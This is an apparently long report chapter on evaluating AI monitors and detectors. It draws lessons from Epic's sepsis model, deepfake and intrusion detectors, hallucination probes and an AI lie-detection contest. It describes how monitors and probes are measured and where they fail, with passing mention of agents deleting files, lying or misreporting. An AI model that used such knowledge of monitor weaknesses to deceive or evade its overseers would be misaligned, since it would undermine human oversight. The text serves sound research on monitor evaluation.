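For an AI monitor, the counterpart of a speaker is a scenario. If a team generates 1,000 transcripts by varying the names and wording in 50 scenarios, and then shuffles the transcripts before splitting them into training and test sets, a probe can learn to recognise the scenarios. The team needs to keep all versions of a scenario in the same set.

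Semmelrock and colleagues describe other kinds of leakage. Researchers can use the test data to choose which inputs a model gets, or train the model on data from a later date than the test cases. An input can also give the answer away. For example, a model could "predict" high blood pressure from prescriptions for blood pressure drugs, but it would be useless for finding undiagnosed patients.

Something similar happened with a widely used hospital alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, an American company whose software holds patient records for a large share of US hospitals, supplies a model that regularly gives each patient a sepsis risk score. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues tested it on 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 4.9% of which involved sepsis, in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset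 of Treatment* (2024). They took each patient's highest score up to a cut-off time and varied that time.

| Scores counted | AUROC | Detection rate | Share of flagged stays with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only scores before clinicians ordered relevant tests or treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

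In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered a test or treatment before the patient met the formal criteria. The model had access to those orders through the patient's record. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, suspected that the data contained the clinicians' own suspicions. Even an accurate alarm is of little use if it goes off after the doctor has ordered antibiotics. Some of the drop may have another cause, because any model has less data early in a patient's stay.

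A test of an agent monitor could go wrong in the same way if its transcripts continue past the point where somebody noticed the problem. A monitor can easily detect that an agent deleted files when the transcript includes the user's angry reply, but by then it is too late to prevent the deletion.

### How common leakage is, and what REFORMS asks for

In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023), Princeton computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan compiled reports of leakage affecting 294 papers in 17 fields. By 2024, their running list had reached 648 papers in 30 fields. They also re-examined research on predicting civil wars, in which complex models had seemed to beat older statistical ones. The advantage largely disappeared once they corrected the leakage.

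These counts show that the error is widespread, but not what share of papers contain it. They include only papers that somebody checked and found faulty, and nobody knows how many of the others would have passed. A field may have many entries because its papers were checked more carefully.

Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues (2023) responded with a reporting standard, *REFORMS*. Nineteen researchers from several disciplines agreed on its 32 items, which fall into eight groups, one of which covers leakage. Authors have to name the population their claim is about, explain where the data came from, and justify treating the data as representative of that population. They also have to report how many cases they had, which cases they excluded and why, and every model they trained. In a detector paper, the list of trained models would show whether the published score was the best of 20. Authors also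 have to supply the exact versions of their data and code, and a script that regenerates all the results.

REFORMS is meant for research that uses a model's performance as evidence for a scientific claim. Kapoor and colleagues exclude research on new machine learning methods, such as a typical NeurIPS paper, because researchers in that area usually try to improve a benchmark score without making a claim about a wider population. This probably excludes most detector papers. But a developer who uses the score to justify removing a safeguard is making a claim about a population, namely its own traffic. Someone then has to answer the questions about representativeness, which the original researchers may never have considered.

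A completed checklist makes omissions easier to spot, but it is still self-reported. A team that doesn't realise its scenarios overlap will mark the leakage items as satisfied.

### Reported and retested performance

Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) searched for every outside test of Epic's prediction tools and compared the pooled results with Epic's own figures in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*. Searching for every test matters because single retests may exist only where somebody already suspected a problem. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested Epic's successor to its original sepsis model. The table shows both papers' results alongside those for deepfakes and web trackers. All values are AUROCs except those in the last row.

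| Detector | Type of retest | Reported | Retested | Source of retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic sepsis model, original | New patients, 3 studies | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | Patel and colleagues |
| Epic deterioration index | New patients, 7 studies | 0.80 | 0.79 | Patel and colleagues |
| Epic readmission model | New patients, 5 studies | 0.73 | 0.70 | Patel and colleagues |
| Epic end-of-life index | New patients, 3 studies | 0.89 | 0.76 | Patel and colleagues |
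| Epic missed-appointment model | New patients, 2 studies | 0.77 | 0.62 | Patel and colleagues |
| Epic sepsis model, revised | New patients, 4 health systems | 0.83–0.86 | 0.82–0.92 | Wong and colleagues |
| Nine free deepfake detectors | Material in circulation | Close to 1 | 0.58 at best | Chandra and colleagues |
| Seven web tracker detectors | Rerun on original test sets | 88–99% accuracy | 88–99% accuracy | Rieder and colleagues |

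In tests on new data, results range from no loss of performance to an almost total loss. Epic's deterioration index, which predicts death or an unplanned move to intensive care, performed almost exactly as well when outsiders tested it as when Epic did. So a developer's own figure can be right, even for a product it sells.

Some of the larger drops come from retests on unusual patients, which are fair tests only for someone who plans to use the detector on similar patients. Two of the three studies of the end-of-life index covered only cancer patients and found AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.71. The third covered 215,731 people aged 65 or over and found 0.82, which is still below Epic's 0.89. The pooled 0.76 therefore understates how well the index would perform in a general hospital. Similarly, the readmission model scored between 0.72 and 0.76 at three hospitals in North Carolina, but 0.51 among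 patients receiving antibiotics at home.

### The Epic sepsis alert and what the company changed

In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, a test of the original sepsis model, which was already running in hundreds of hospitals. The model had an AUROC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays. At the hospital's alert threshold, it flagged 18% of patients and missed 67% of those with sepsis. About one in eight flagged patients had sepsis.

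Much of the disagreement with Epic was about which cases and scores to count. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the researcher Karandeep Singh explained that Epic had identified cases from billing records and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened. The retest used clinical criteria and left out scores from after a clinician had acted. Singh thought Epic had measured something of little use to a hospital, but he did not accuse it of miscalculating.

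Results also varied widely between hospitals. In the studies that Patel and colleagues pooled, the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across 11 sites, all below Epic's range. Two of those 11 results come from the same Michigan hospitals in overlapping years, so they are not fully independent. When Wong and colleagues ran the original model alongside its successor, using a different definition of sepsis, the original scored between 0.65 and 0.84 across four health systems, and Epic's figure was about right at one of them.

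Epic released the revised model to customers in August 2022. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022), the company adopted an international consensus definition of sepsis and said it had begun the work in February 2021, a few months before the critical study appeared. It also switched to a different type of model, which each hospital can tune on its own past patients.

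Epic's revised sepsis model beat the original in all four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, across 227,091 hospital visits. Its AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when they counted only scores from before clinicians showed any sign of suspecting sepsis, a test the original had failed. The results also supported Epic's own figures for the new model, although Wong and colleagues could cite no publication for those figures, only a video call with two Epic employees.

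The good AUROCs don't reflect several practical problems. The model can't give a reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis before then, who made up 30% of all sepsis cases in Michigan. A threshold that catches 60% of the remaining cases there catches only about 42% of the total. When the threshold was set to catch 60% of the remaining cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The threshold needed to do this ranged from 14 to 37 on a 100-point scale, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss far more cases than it expected, or flag far more patients.

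The alerts may also have influenced the labels. The study counted a case as sepsis only if clinicians had ordered antibiotics and a culture, and an alert can prompt them to order both. Wong and colleagues found no rise in sepsis rates after the new model went live, which suggests that this effect was small. The same problem could arise with AI monitors if the reviewers who label the test cases have seen the monitor's flags.

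Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, 2026) ran the revised model without local tuning on 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area. Staff did not see the scores, so alerts could not affect the labels. With one score per patient, the AUROC was 0.86, in line with Epic's figure. When Tuttle and colleagues treated every hour as a separate prediction of whether sepsis would start within the next eight hours, the AUROC fell to 0.62 and the number of false alerts per true alert rose from 6 to 24.

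Clinicians get alerts hour by hour, so the lower figure is closer to their experience. The per-patient method also favours the model because patients without sepsis usually leave within hours and have less time to set off a false alarm. But 0.62 may be unusually low. Wong and colleagues also scored individual predictions, with a 12-hour limit, and found AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.85 for locally tuned versions. Choosing whether to score whole stays or single predictions is like choosing whether to score an agent's full run or its individual turns. Here that choice changed the AUROC by more than most changes of hospital did.

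By August 2025, four years after the first critical retest, 95 health care organisations were using the revised model and more than 100 still had the original.

### Deepfake detectors on material in circulation

Chandra and colleagues built their test from media that users of social networks and of a free checking service had flagged as possibly fake. It has 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, in 52 languages. They chose the detectors before running any experiments and dropped none because of its results. Average AUROC, which is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for random guessing, was 50% lower than on the original test sets for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images.

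The items in the test are harder to classify than ordinary traffic. People tend to submit things they can't judge for themselves, so both the fakes and the genuine items are unusually confusing. Detectors would probably do better on a platform that scanned every upload, but a journalist with a doubtful video needs them to work on the hard cases.

Commercial detectors and free detectors retrained on part of the new material did better than the original free ones, but none matched trained human analysts. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) notes that no commercial system in the test reached 90% accuracy. Chandra and colleagues consider 90% achievable because their labellers disagreed on fewer than 10% of items. The commercial detectors' audio results may overstate their accuracy. When the researchers couldn't trace a recording to its source, they labelled it fake only if it had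 audible signs of fakery and at least two commercial detectors agreed it was fake.

Later tests had similar results. *Fit for Purpose?* (2025) tested paid and free tools on political deepfakes that people had shared on social media since 2018. The paid tools again did better, but none did well. Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues (2026), in *VendorBench-100*, compared 36 detectors on 100 deliberately difficult images and again found that commercial services typically did best. Some detectors ranked the images well but did poorly at their default thresholds.

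Of those 100 images, 79 were fake, so a program that labelled every image fake would be 79% accurate. Deshmukh and colleagues therefore ranked the detectors by a measure that gives such a program a score of zero. The test is too small to reliably distinguish detectors that perform similarly, because it has only 21 genuine images and each mistake on one of them changes the false alarm rate by almost five percentage points.

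### Doubts about web tracker detectors

Rieder and colleagues also assessed how well the 59 studies had tested their detectors, and the results were less reassuring than those of the reruns. Most researchers label their test data with filter lists, which are lists of known tracking addresses that volunteers maintain for ad blockers. The detectors are meant to replace or extend these lists. With these labels, however, finding a tracker that is missing from the list counts as a false alarm, and a detector that has only learned the list gets a high score.

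Most of the studies also tested on data from a single point in time, although experiments over longer periods show that performance changes over time. In most studies, the researchers never loaded a live website with the detector running, so they couldn't tell whether blocking the flagged items would break the page.

Rieder and colleagues nevertheless conclude from about 25 years of high scores that the detectors work and that the core problem of tracker detection is solved. But if most of those studies took their labels from the same few lists, they share the lists' errors, and their agreement is weaker evidence than the number of papers suggests. The detectors may well work, but a test on live websites, with labels that people made independently of the lists, would be much better evidence.

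### Shrinkage in psychology and cancer biology

The best-known measurements of how much published effects shrink come from projects that repeated whole experiments. The Open Science Collaboration, a group of psychologists, repeated 100 published studies in *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015). The average effect, expressed as a correlation, fell from 0.40 to 0.20. Results were statistically significant in 97% of the original studies and 36% of the repeats.

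Errington and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology*, repeated 50 laboratory experiments from 23 papers. The median effect was 85% smaller than in the original papers. They had planned to repeat 193 experiments from 53 papers but had to abandon most, partly because the papers lacked necessary details and some of the original researchers did not help.

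Both projects repeated the original methods as closely as they could on new samples. Selection for striking results would produce this kind of shrinkage, as in the earlier example of 20 equally good variants. Small differences in materials or participants could add to it.

### Whether these are fair comparisons for AI monitors

Repeat tests in psychology and cancer biology are poor guides to how much to discount a detector's published score. Many of the original experiments in those fields were small and measured effects barely distinguishable from zero, and selective reporting inflates such results the most. When a detector has an AUROC of 0.95 on 2,000 cases, little of that score can be due to luck. If the score falls sharply in use, the reason is more likely to be data leakage or a difference between the test cases and real ones.

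The sepsis model is a closer match to an AI monitor. It scans a stream of records for something rare, flags cases for busy people to check, and came with a performance figure from the company that built it. Its main failure was relying on signs that somebody had already noticed the problem, which could happen with any monitor that reads a running log. But a hospital buys its model from a vendor that developed it on other hospitals' patients, while a large AI developer can build a monitor for its own system and test it on its own traffic. Tuning on local patients may partly explain why the revised sepsis model did well.

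AI developers are also at a disadvantage compared with hospitals, because nobody has records of an AI system's undiscovered failures. Patients with sepsis get visibly worse, so a hospital eventually learns about most of the cases its alarm missed, and the people who retested Epic's model could look those cases up in old records.

Deepfake detectors made errors because the tools for making fakes changed after researchers had assembled the training data. The systems that AI monitors watch also change with every new model release, and Shire and Kim found with their probes that an update alone can make an existing threshold unreliable. The drop in performance may be smaller for a monitor that is itself a general-purpose language model, since it did not learn its task from one narrow collection of examples, but this would still need to be tested.

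Outsiders have retested AI lie detectors (see "Whether the test cases represent real failures") and guard models (see "Benchmark saturation and contamination"), which provides some direct evidence. For other kinds of monitor, retests in medicine and deepfake detection suggest that a published figure that has held up only in a rerun could be right or almost worthless, and that there is no way to tell which from its size.

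### Results that no outsider can repeat

Many published results are never rerun. Semmelrock and colleagues report that only about a third of machine learning researchers share their data and that even fewer share their code. In radiomics, which extracts measurements from medical scans, only 16 of 257 recent papers shared their data or used public datasets.

AI monitors are even harder to retest because the system being watched is often private too. Only Google has access to the activations that the Gemini probes use, so outsiders can't rerun or rebuild those probes without the company's help. Zhang and colleagues' probes, by contrast, use a model that anyone can download. Text monitors are easier to copy if the developer publishes their instructions, but companies can change the language model behind them. Kapoor and colleagues warn that this can happen without adequate notice and that the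 models may answer the same question differently each time, so even the original team may be unable to repeat its result a year later.

Testing a detector on new data doesn't require its code. Epic's model is proprietary, but Michigan's researchers could test it because their hospital had the scores and the patients' records. An outsider who can submit cases and see the results can measure a detection rate and a false alarm rate without knowing how the detector works. The owner can't tune the detector to the test without seeing the answers beforehand.

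Chandra and colleagues tested 22 commercial deepfake detectors from seven companies in this way, and none of the companies had seen the test data. Such tests are useful because outsiders rarely check the accuracy figures that vendors advertise, and authorities have taken action over some false ones (see "What developers and regulators ask of monitor evidence"). The researchers' contracts required them to keep each company's results anonymous, so a reader can learn how well the best commercial detector did but not which company sells it.

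## Weak baselines

A published detection rate can be reproducible and still be a poor reason to adopt a detector, because a simpler method might have caught the same cases. Researchers therefore compare their detector with a baseline, a simpler or existing method that it should outperform. A baseline is weak if the comparison understates how well it can perform.

Suppose a paper reports that a new probe catches 85% of bad transcripts at a 1% false alarm rate, while a text monitor catches 60%. The researchers gave the monitor a one-sentence instruction. With a page of instructions and a few examples, it would have caught 83%. The 85% figure is correct, but a developer that already runs a well-instructed monitor would gain 2 percentage points by switching, not 25, and might reasonably decide not to switch.

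A baseline also shows how hard the test is. If a detector gets an AUROC of 0.86 and counting the words in each answer gets 0.84, the detector may rely on little more than answer length.

Comparisons usually go wrong in one of these ways:

- The researchers tune their own detector and leave the rival on its default settings. Bilot and Pasquier (2025), in *Toward Practical and Usable Provenance-based Intrusion Detection Systems*, list this among the common faults of research on computer intrusions. A contest avoids it, because each team tunes its own entry (see "Benchmark saturation and contamination" for one on lie detection).
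- The rival is out of date. A text monitor built on a two-year-old language model is a poor guide to what the same instructions would achieve with a current one.
- The rival gets less training data, computing power or input. A probe that reads a whole transcript has an unfair advantage over one that reads only the last word.
- Nobody tries a trivial method. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, examined a dataset for telling AI-written text from human text and found that a signal responding mainly to punctuation had an AUROC of 0.82. The AI texts were more likely to end in a full stop. Anyone who had first tried a rule based on the last character would have noticed.

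### Weak baselines in research on fluid equations

In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) carefully counted weak baselines in physics papers that used machine learning to solve the equations for flowing air, water and plasma. Standard solvers typically divide space into a grid, and a finer grid gives a more accurate answer but takes longer. The main attraction of a learned solver is speed.

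McGreivy and Hakim set two rules for comparing a learned solver fairly with a standard one. Researchers must compare the two at equal accuracy or equal running time, because otherwise the learned solver gets credit for speed that the standard one could have matched with a coarser grid. The standard solver must also be efficient for the equation being solved.

The search covered the publication lists of 258 researchers and every paper that cited either of two key articles. It found 82 papers that compared a learned solver's speed with a standard one's, and 76 of them claimed the learned solver was faster. Of those 76, 60 (79%) broke at least one rule, 2 more may have, and 14 passed. McGreivy and Hakim passed papers when they were unsure, so doubtful cases don't inflate the count, although the grades are two people's judgement. The papers that passed tended to report smaller improvements.

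They then repeated ten of the comparisons with a stronger standard solver, which did better than the learned solver in seven. One learned solver's advantage fell from about 1,000 times faster to 7 times faster, because a better standard method needed a grid of only 7 by 7 cells where the original comparison had used 64 by 64. Another learned solver went from 24 times faster than the standard solver to 10 times slower. The ten comparisons came mostly from highly cited papers on simple problems, so seven in ten isn't an estimate for the whole field.

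McGreivy and Hakim also looked for reporting bias. In a random sample of 232 abstracts that mentioned experimental results, 94.8% mentioned only positive ones and none mentioned only negative ones. Three of the reviewed papers used a weaker baseline in the abstract than in the body.

McGreivy and Hakim also tested for bias using 60 papers on a popular type of learned solver that specialists know to be slower than standard ones. Only 5 of these papers (8%) gave the speed comparison in the abstract, compared with 61 of the 76 papers (80%) that claimed to beat a standard solver. Part of that gap comes from how McGreivy and Hakim chose the papers, since they included a paper in the 76 only if it compared speeds somewhere. Only 7 of the 60 did, and 5 of those 7 (71%) put the comparison in the abstract, which is close to the 80%. The other 53 never mentioned how the speeds compared, which is better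 evidence of bias.

The 79% figure does not carry over to AI detectors. McGreivy and Hakim blame weak baselines partly on machine learning researchers' limited knowledge of standard solvers, and say that even specialists find it hard to predict which solver will be fastest. Detector researchers know their main baseline much better. It is a language model instructed to look for lies, which takes minutes to set up. Detector results also can't be exaggerated as much, because an AUROC can't exceed 1, while a claimed speed-up can be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

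The other causes that McGreivy and Hakim identify, researchers' freedom to choose what they compare and the rewards for positive results, also exist in detector research. Their rules are easy to apply to detectors too, which should be compared at the same false alarm rate and against the best alternative that an operator could afford.

### Hallucination probes, output confidence and answer length

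A hallucination is a fluent but false statement by a language model. Researchers have trained many probes to detect hallucinations from a model's activations. A much simpler method uses output confidence, which is roughly the average probability the model gave each piece of text in its answer. The model already computes these probabilities when it writes.

*Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on 500 trivia questions and seven language models. All values are AUROCs.

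| Model | Parameters | Best probe | Output confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 117 million | 0.677 | 0.645 |
| Pythia-160M | 160 million | 0.583 | 0.575 |
| Pythia-410M | 410 million | 0.668 | 0.711 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.4 billion | 0.726 | 0.749 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 0.705 | 0.730 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 6.9 billion | 0.660 | 0.761 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 billion | 0.671 | 0.752 |

Confidence did better in the five models with at least 410 million parameters. The largest gap is 0.157 in the paper's abstract but 0.101 in its results table. With 500 questions, each AUROC for these models has a standard error between 0.02 and 0.03, so the three smaller gaps could be chance, but the two larger ones probably aren't.

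Roy and colleagues reported each probe's best result across five positions in the answer, which favoured the probes in the comparison. But they trained each probe on only about 400 questions, and more training data might have closed the gap. All seven models are also tiny by current standards.

Confidence isn't always a strong baseline either. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared five hallucination detectors on three sets of questions. A confidence measure ranked first on answers from a Llama model, with an average AUROC of 0.784, and last on answers from a Mistral model, with 0.635. A researcher who tested only one simple method could therefore have picked a weak one by accident.

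The study also tried answer length, since false answers tended to be longer. On the Llama answers, the best length measure was how much the length varied when the model answered the same question repeatedly. It scored 0.751 and beat two of the five detectors. On the Mistral answers, average length scored 0.713 and beat four. The best detector beat length only narrowly in both cases. In *HalluCXR* (2026), a study of AI systems that describe chest X-rays, length alone reached an AUROC of 0.843. Adding confidence and two other kinds of information raised it only to 0.858.

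Length can also distort the labels. Many earlier studies counted an answer as false if it shared too few words with a reference answer, and nearly all long answers failed that test, whether or not they were true. This made detectors that responded to length look better than they were. When *The Illusion of Progress* switched to labels from a language model, which agreed better with human judgement, the confidence measure's AUROC for Mistral fell from 0.852 to 0.584 on one set of questions. The measure's average AUROC for Llama across all three sets hardly changed.

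Researchers can check whether length explains a detector's lead by comparing detectors on answers of similar length. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) compared a detector called the Latent Critic with a baseline, a separate language model, in four length bands. The Latent Critic scored higher in all four, with AUROCs of 0.955 to 0.980 against the baseline's 0.894 to 0.968. Length therefore can't explain its lead, though better instructions for the baseline might reduce it.

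Confidence and length may be much weaker baselines for other problems. A model can give high probability to every word of a deliberate lie, and a harmful command can be very short. In one set of lie-detection tests, prompted models outperformed fine-tuned detectors, while in another, probes from the research organisation FAR.AI outperformed text monitors (see "Whether the test cases represent real failures").

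### Sparse-autoencoder probes and ordinary probes

A sparse autoencoder is a neural network that converts a language model's activations into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero for any given text. Ideally, each number stands for a recognisable concept, such as "mentions of living rooms". Researchers hoped that probes trained on these numbers would need fewer training examples and work better on unfamiliar text than probes trained on the raw activations.

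Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether adding sparse-autoencoder probes to five ordinary methods improved results on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks. For each task, they picked the best method on one set of data and measured its performance on another, first without the new probes and then with them. With plenty of data, they picked the new probes for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Adding the probes brought no average improvement when examples were scarce or one answer was rare. In direct comparisons, ordinary probes also did better when some labels were wrong or the test text differed from the training text.

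This design is better than counting how often a new method wins, because a method that wins on a few tasks helps only if people can tell in advance which tasks those are.

The study also shows how a weak baseline can create an apparent advantage. The ordinary probes read the model's activations only at the last piece of text. When Kantamneni and colleagues let the sparse-autoencoder probes use the whole text, those probes' share of wins rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. The share fell to 8.7% when an ordinary probe could also use the whole text, so more than half of the apparent wins had come from giving one side more input. Bricken and colleagues had reported a slight advantage for sparse-autoencoder probes in 2024, but they used a single dataset and a way of reading the whole text that works poorly for ordinary probes.

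Later results mostly agree. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) used artificial activations with known right answers. Ordinary probes had an average F1 score of 0.974, while the best sparse autoencoder reached about 0.88. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only if a detector catches most real cases and most of its flags are real. For deception, *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) found no clear gain from sparse-autoencoder features in one model, although they helped some probes on cases where deception was mixed up with harmful requests.

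Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that further tuning might help the sparse-autoencoder probes, but argue that researchers should then put the same effort into the baseline. They do not dismiss sparse autoencoders, which people also use to study how models work.

### Simple and elaborate intrusion detectors

Some intrusion detectors do much the same job as an agent monitor. They build a graph of the programs, files and network connections in a computer's activity log, and flag activity that differs from their training data. Many published versions use large neural networks and have near-perfect reported results.

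*Sometimes Simpler is Better* describes rebuilding eight of these systems in a common framework. In their summary of that work, Bilot and Pasquier report that a far simpler detector, Velox, matched the best of the elaborate ones while using much less time and memory. Velox predicts the type of each event from the names of the two items involved, such as a program and a file, and treats the event as suspicious if the prediction is badly wrong. The same research group invented Velox, so this result needs as much caution as any inventor's test of their own system.

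*How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues, 2026) tests an even simpler baseline, an allowlist that uses no machine learning and flags any program whose name or location did not appear in the training data. It compares the allowlist on four datasets with Velox, two published detectors with more elaborate designs, and Theseus, a new detector introduced in the paper.

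| Dataset | F1 of allowlist | F1 of best learned detector | False alarm rate of allowlist | False alarm rate of best learned detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cadets | 0.021 | 0.007 | 0.12% | 0.01% |
| FiveDirections | 0.006 | 0.000 | 0.14% | 0.01% or less |
| Trace | 0.107 | 0.008 | 0.03% | Below 0.01% |
| Theia | 0.273 | 0.251 | 0.24% | 0.01% |

The allowlist had the highest F1 on every dataset, but all the scores on the first two were close to zero, so its lead there means little. The comparison also breaks McGreivy and Hakim's rule about equal accuracy, as adapted to detectors, because the allowlist raised many more false alarms than the learned detectors it beat. Guerra and colleagues had set very high thresholds for the learned detectors. When they lowered the threshold for Theseus on Theia, its F1 rose to 0.623 at a false alarm rate of 0.03%, much better than the allowlist on both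 measures. But they found this improvement on the test data, and an operator would have had to choose the threshold without seeing those results.

Theia's logs were also the most complete, with 87% of the descriptive fields filled in, compared with 24% to 53% in the others. An elaborate detector may need detailed logs to beat a list of names.

Some researchers dispute that simple detectors are good enough. Buchta, Kleiner and colleagues (2026), in *GRASP*, report that their graph-based detector outperformed Velox and that they could not reliably reproduce Velox's published results. They attribute those results partly to lucky runs and to settings chosen separately for each dataset. Simple methods can thus benefit from selective reporting as easily as complicated ones. But Buchta and colleagues were also testing a detector they had invented, and Guerra and colleagues did not include GRASP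 in their comparison.

### When a tie with the baseline is good enough

A detector that only matches the baseline can still be worth having if it costs less. If a developer can afford to run a text monitor on only a random tenth of its traffic, a monitor that catches 70% of the bad transcripts it checks will catch about 7% of all bad transcripts. A probe with the same detection rate that is cheap enough to run on all traffic will catch about 70%. The Google DeepMind probes described earlier could therefore be valuable just because they cost little. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) adds that probes are cheap to retrain and easy to attach to a model that keeps changing.

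Speed can also matter. Roy and colleagues point out that a probe can flag a likely hallucination before the model starts its answer, whereas output confidence isn't available until the answer has begun. But the early warning is less accurate. For Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's AUROC before the answer was 0.630, compared with 0.752 for output confidence afterwards. That may be enough to trigger a search for sources, but it is a poor basis for refusing to answer.

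A third reason is that two equally good detectors may miss different cases. Roy and colleagues therefore suggest combining probes with confidence scores, but they did not test the combination. Combining a probe with a language model helped in the Google DeepMind tests. A developer still has to measure whether a new detector's errors differ enough from those of the detector it already has.

### How to measure the extra cases caught

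The obvious way is to run both detectors and count how many more bad cases they catch together. This overstates the benefit, because the second detector also adds false alarms, and the first could have caught more cases by itself if the operator had allowed it that many. The fair comparison holds the total false alarm rate fixed:

extra cases caught = *D*(both, *f*) − *D*(old, *f*),

where *D* is the number of bad cases caught and *f* is the false alarm rate of the whole setup.

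In this invented example, a developer has 100 bad transcripts and 10,000 harmless ones. Its existing monitor and a new probe each catch 70 of the bad transcripts at a 1% false alarm rate. The table shows what happens if they miss mostly different bad transcripts and if they miss mostly the same ones.

| Setup | Harmless transcripts flagged | Bad ones caught if misses differ | Bad ones caught if misses are similar |
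|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor alone | 100 | 70 | 70 |
| Both, thresholds unchanged | 180 | 85 | 74 |
| Monitor alone, lower threshold | 180 | 76 | 76 |
| Both, higher thresholds | 100 | 80 | 66 |

With the thresholds unchanged, adding the probe seems to help whether the two detectors' misses differ or are similar. The number of bad transcripts caught rises from 70 to 85 if the misses differ, and to 74 if they are similar. But false alarms also rise, from 100 to 180. If the developer can review only 100 false alarms, it has to raise both thresholds. Each detector then catches 62 bad transcripts and flags 55 harmless ones, 10 of which are flagged by both. If their misses differ, the two together catch 80 bad transcripts, 10 more than without the probe. If their misses are similar, they catch 66, and the developer would have done better to leave the probe out.

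Instead of just splitting the false alarms equally, a developer can try many pairs of thresholds, including pairs that switch one detector off, and keep the pair that catches the most bad cases within the limit. As with any choice among many variants, the developer should count the extra catches on cases that weren't used to make the choice.

The gain of 10 also needs a margin of error. Suppose the combination catches 14 transcripts that the monitor alone misses, but misses 4 that the monitor alone catches. A standard 95% interval for the gain then runs from about 2 to 18. The probe probably helps, but 100 bad transcripts are too few to show whether it helps enough to justify running it.

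## Benchmark saturation and contamination

A fair comparison between two detectors also needs a test on which the better one can score higher. Researchers often use benchmarks, fixed sets of test cases that many teams share, but these become less useful for comparing detectors as they are used.

A benchmark is saturated when scores on it are so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes better methods from worse ones. The scores may still be accurate. For example, if every lie in a benchmark is as blatant as "Paris is in Spain", good and mediocre detectors will both catch nearly all of them. The ranking of the top detectors is then mostly due to chance, and a score of 99% is little evidence that a detector can catch subtler lies.

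A benchmark is contaminated for a particular detector if that detector's training data included test items or close copies of them, which is a form of leakage. Contamination inflates scores and can also change how detectors rank, because they have rarely all trained on the same data. Suppose one detector catches 80% of unfamiliar cases and another catches 70%. If the weaker one has memorised half of the test cases, it catches all of those and 70% of the rest, so it scores 85% and ranks above the stronger one, which scores 80%.

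Researchers can also overfit to a test set that no detector has trained on. This happens when they test on it repeatedly and keep every change that raises the score, including changes that help only on those cases. Like picking the best of many variants, this favours the team that makes the most attempts.

New test cases made the same way as the originals remove the effects of contamination and reuse, but fixing saturation requires harder cases.

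### The Aletheia's Quest contest

In July 2026, research teams competed to build the best detector of AI lies. According to the contest's website, Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026), nine independent teams prepared the datasets, and the final ranking would use each detector's average AUROC on test sets that contestants had not seen. (The section "Whether the test cases represent real failures" covers what counted as a lie.) EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that led for most of the month, has published an account of the contest.

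The suspect models came from three families, Qwen 3.5, Gemma 3 and Nemotron 3 Super, and included versions with extra training that changed how they lied. In the black-box track, a detector could use the conversation, query the suspect model and use a small separate language model as a judge. In the white-box track, it could also use the suspect model's activations and output probabilities. Detectors had no internet access and had 30 minutes for each set of 400 answers. Thirty teams signed up, and 19 submitted entries.

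During the contest, teams could test their detectors on two validation sets, Iris and Notus, and see the scores on a public leaderboard. They could submit every 30 minutes, or up to 48 times a day. The organisers also supplied simple baselines, including a text judge. The table shows AUROCs averaged over the three model families.

| Detector | Iris | Notus |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers' text judge | 0.961 | 0.556 |
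| EleutherAI's final black-box detector | 0.966 | 0.885 |
| EleutherAI's final white-box detector | 0.987 | 0.903 |

The text judge had nearly saturated Iris before any entries were submitted. Two EleutherAI researchers and their coding agents built about 290 detector modules, and their best black-box method gained 0.005 on Iris and 0.33 on Notus. Iris therefore barely affected the black-box ranking, although it made up half of every average. The judge was excellent on Iris and barely better than chance on Notus, but would seem middling from its average of 0.758.

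EleutherAI suspects that the judge did well because many of the lies were false statements about the world, which a judge can check against its own knowledge. In a separate experiment, the team took 60 trivia questions that a Gemma model always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong, and paired all 120 with the same claim not to know the answer, so the wording could not reveal which claims were false. Three judges still reached AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76, and checking only whether a small judge could answer the question gave about 0.82. Language models tend to answer the same questions correctly, so a judge's own ability to answer is a clue to whether Gemma could. A near-perfect score on factual lies may therefore reflect good fact-checking, which is of limited use when an agent misreports something that only it has seen.

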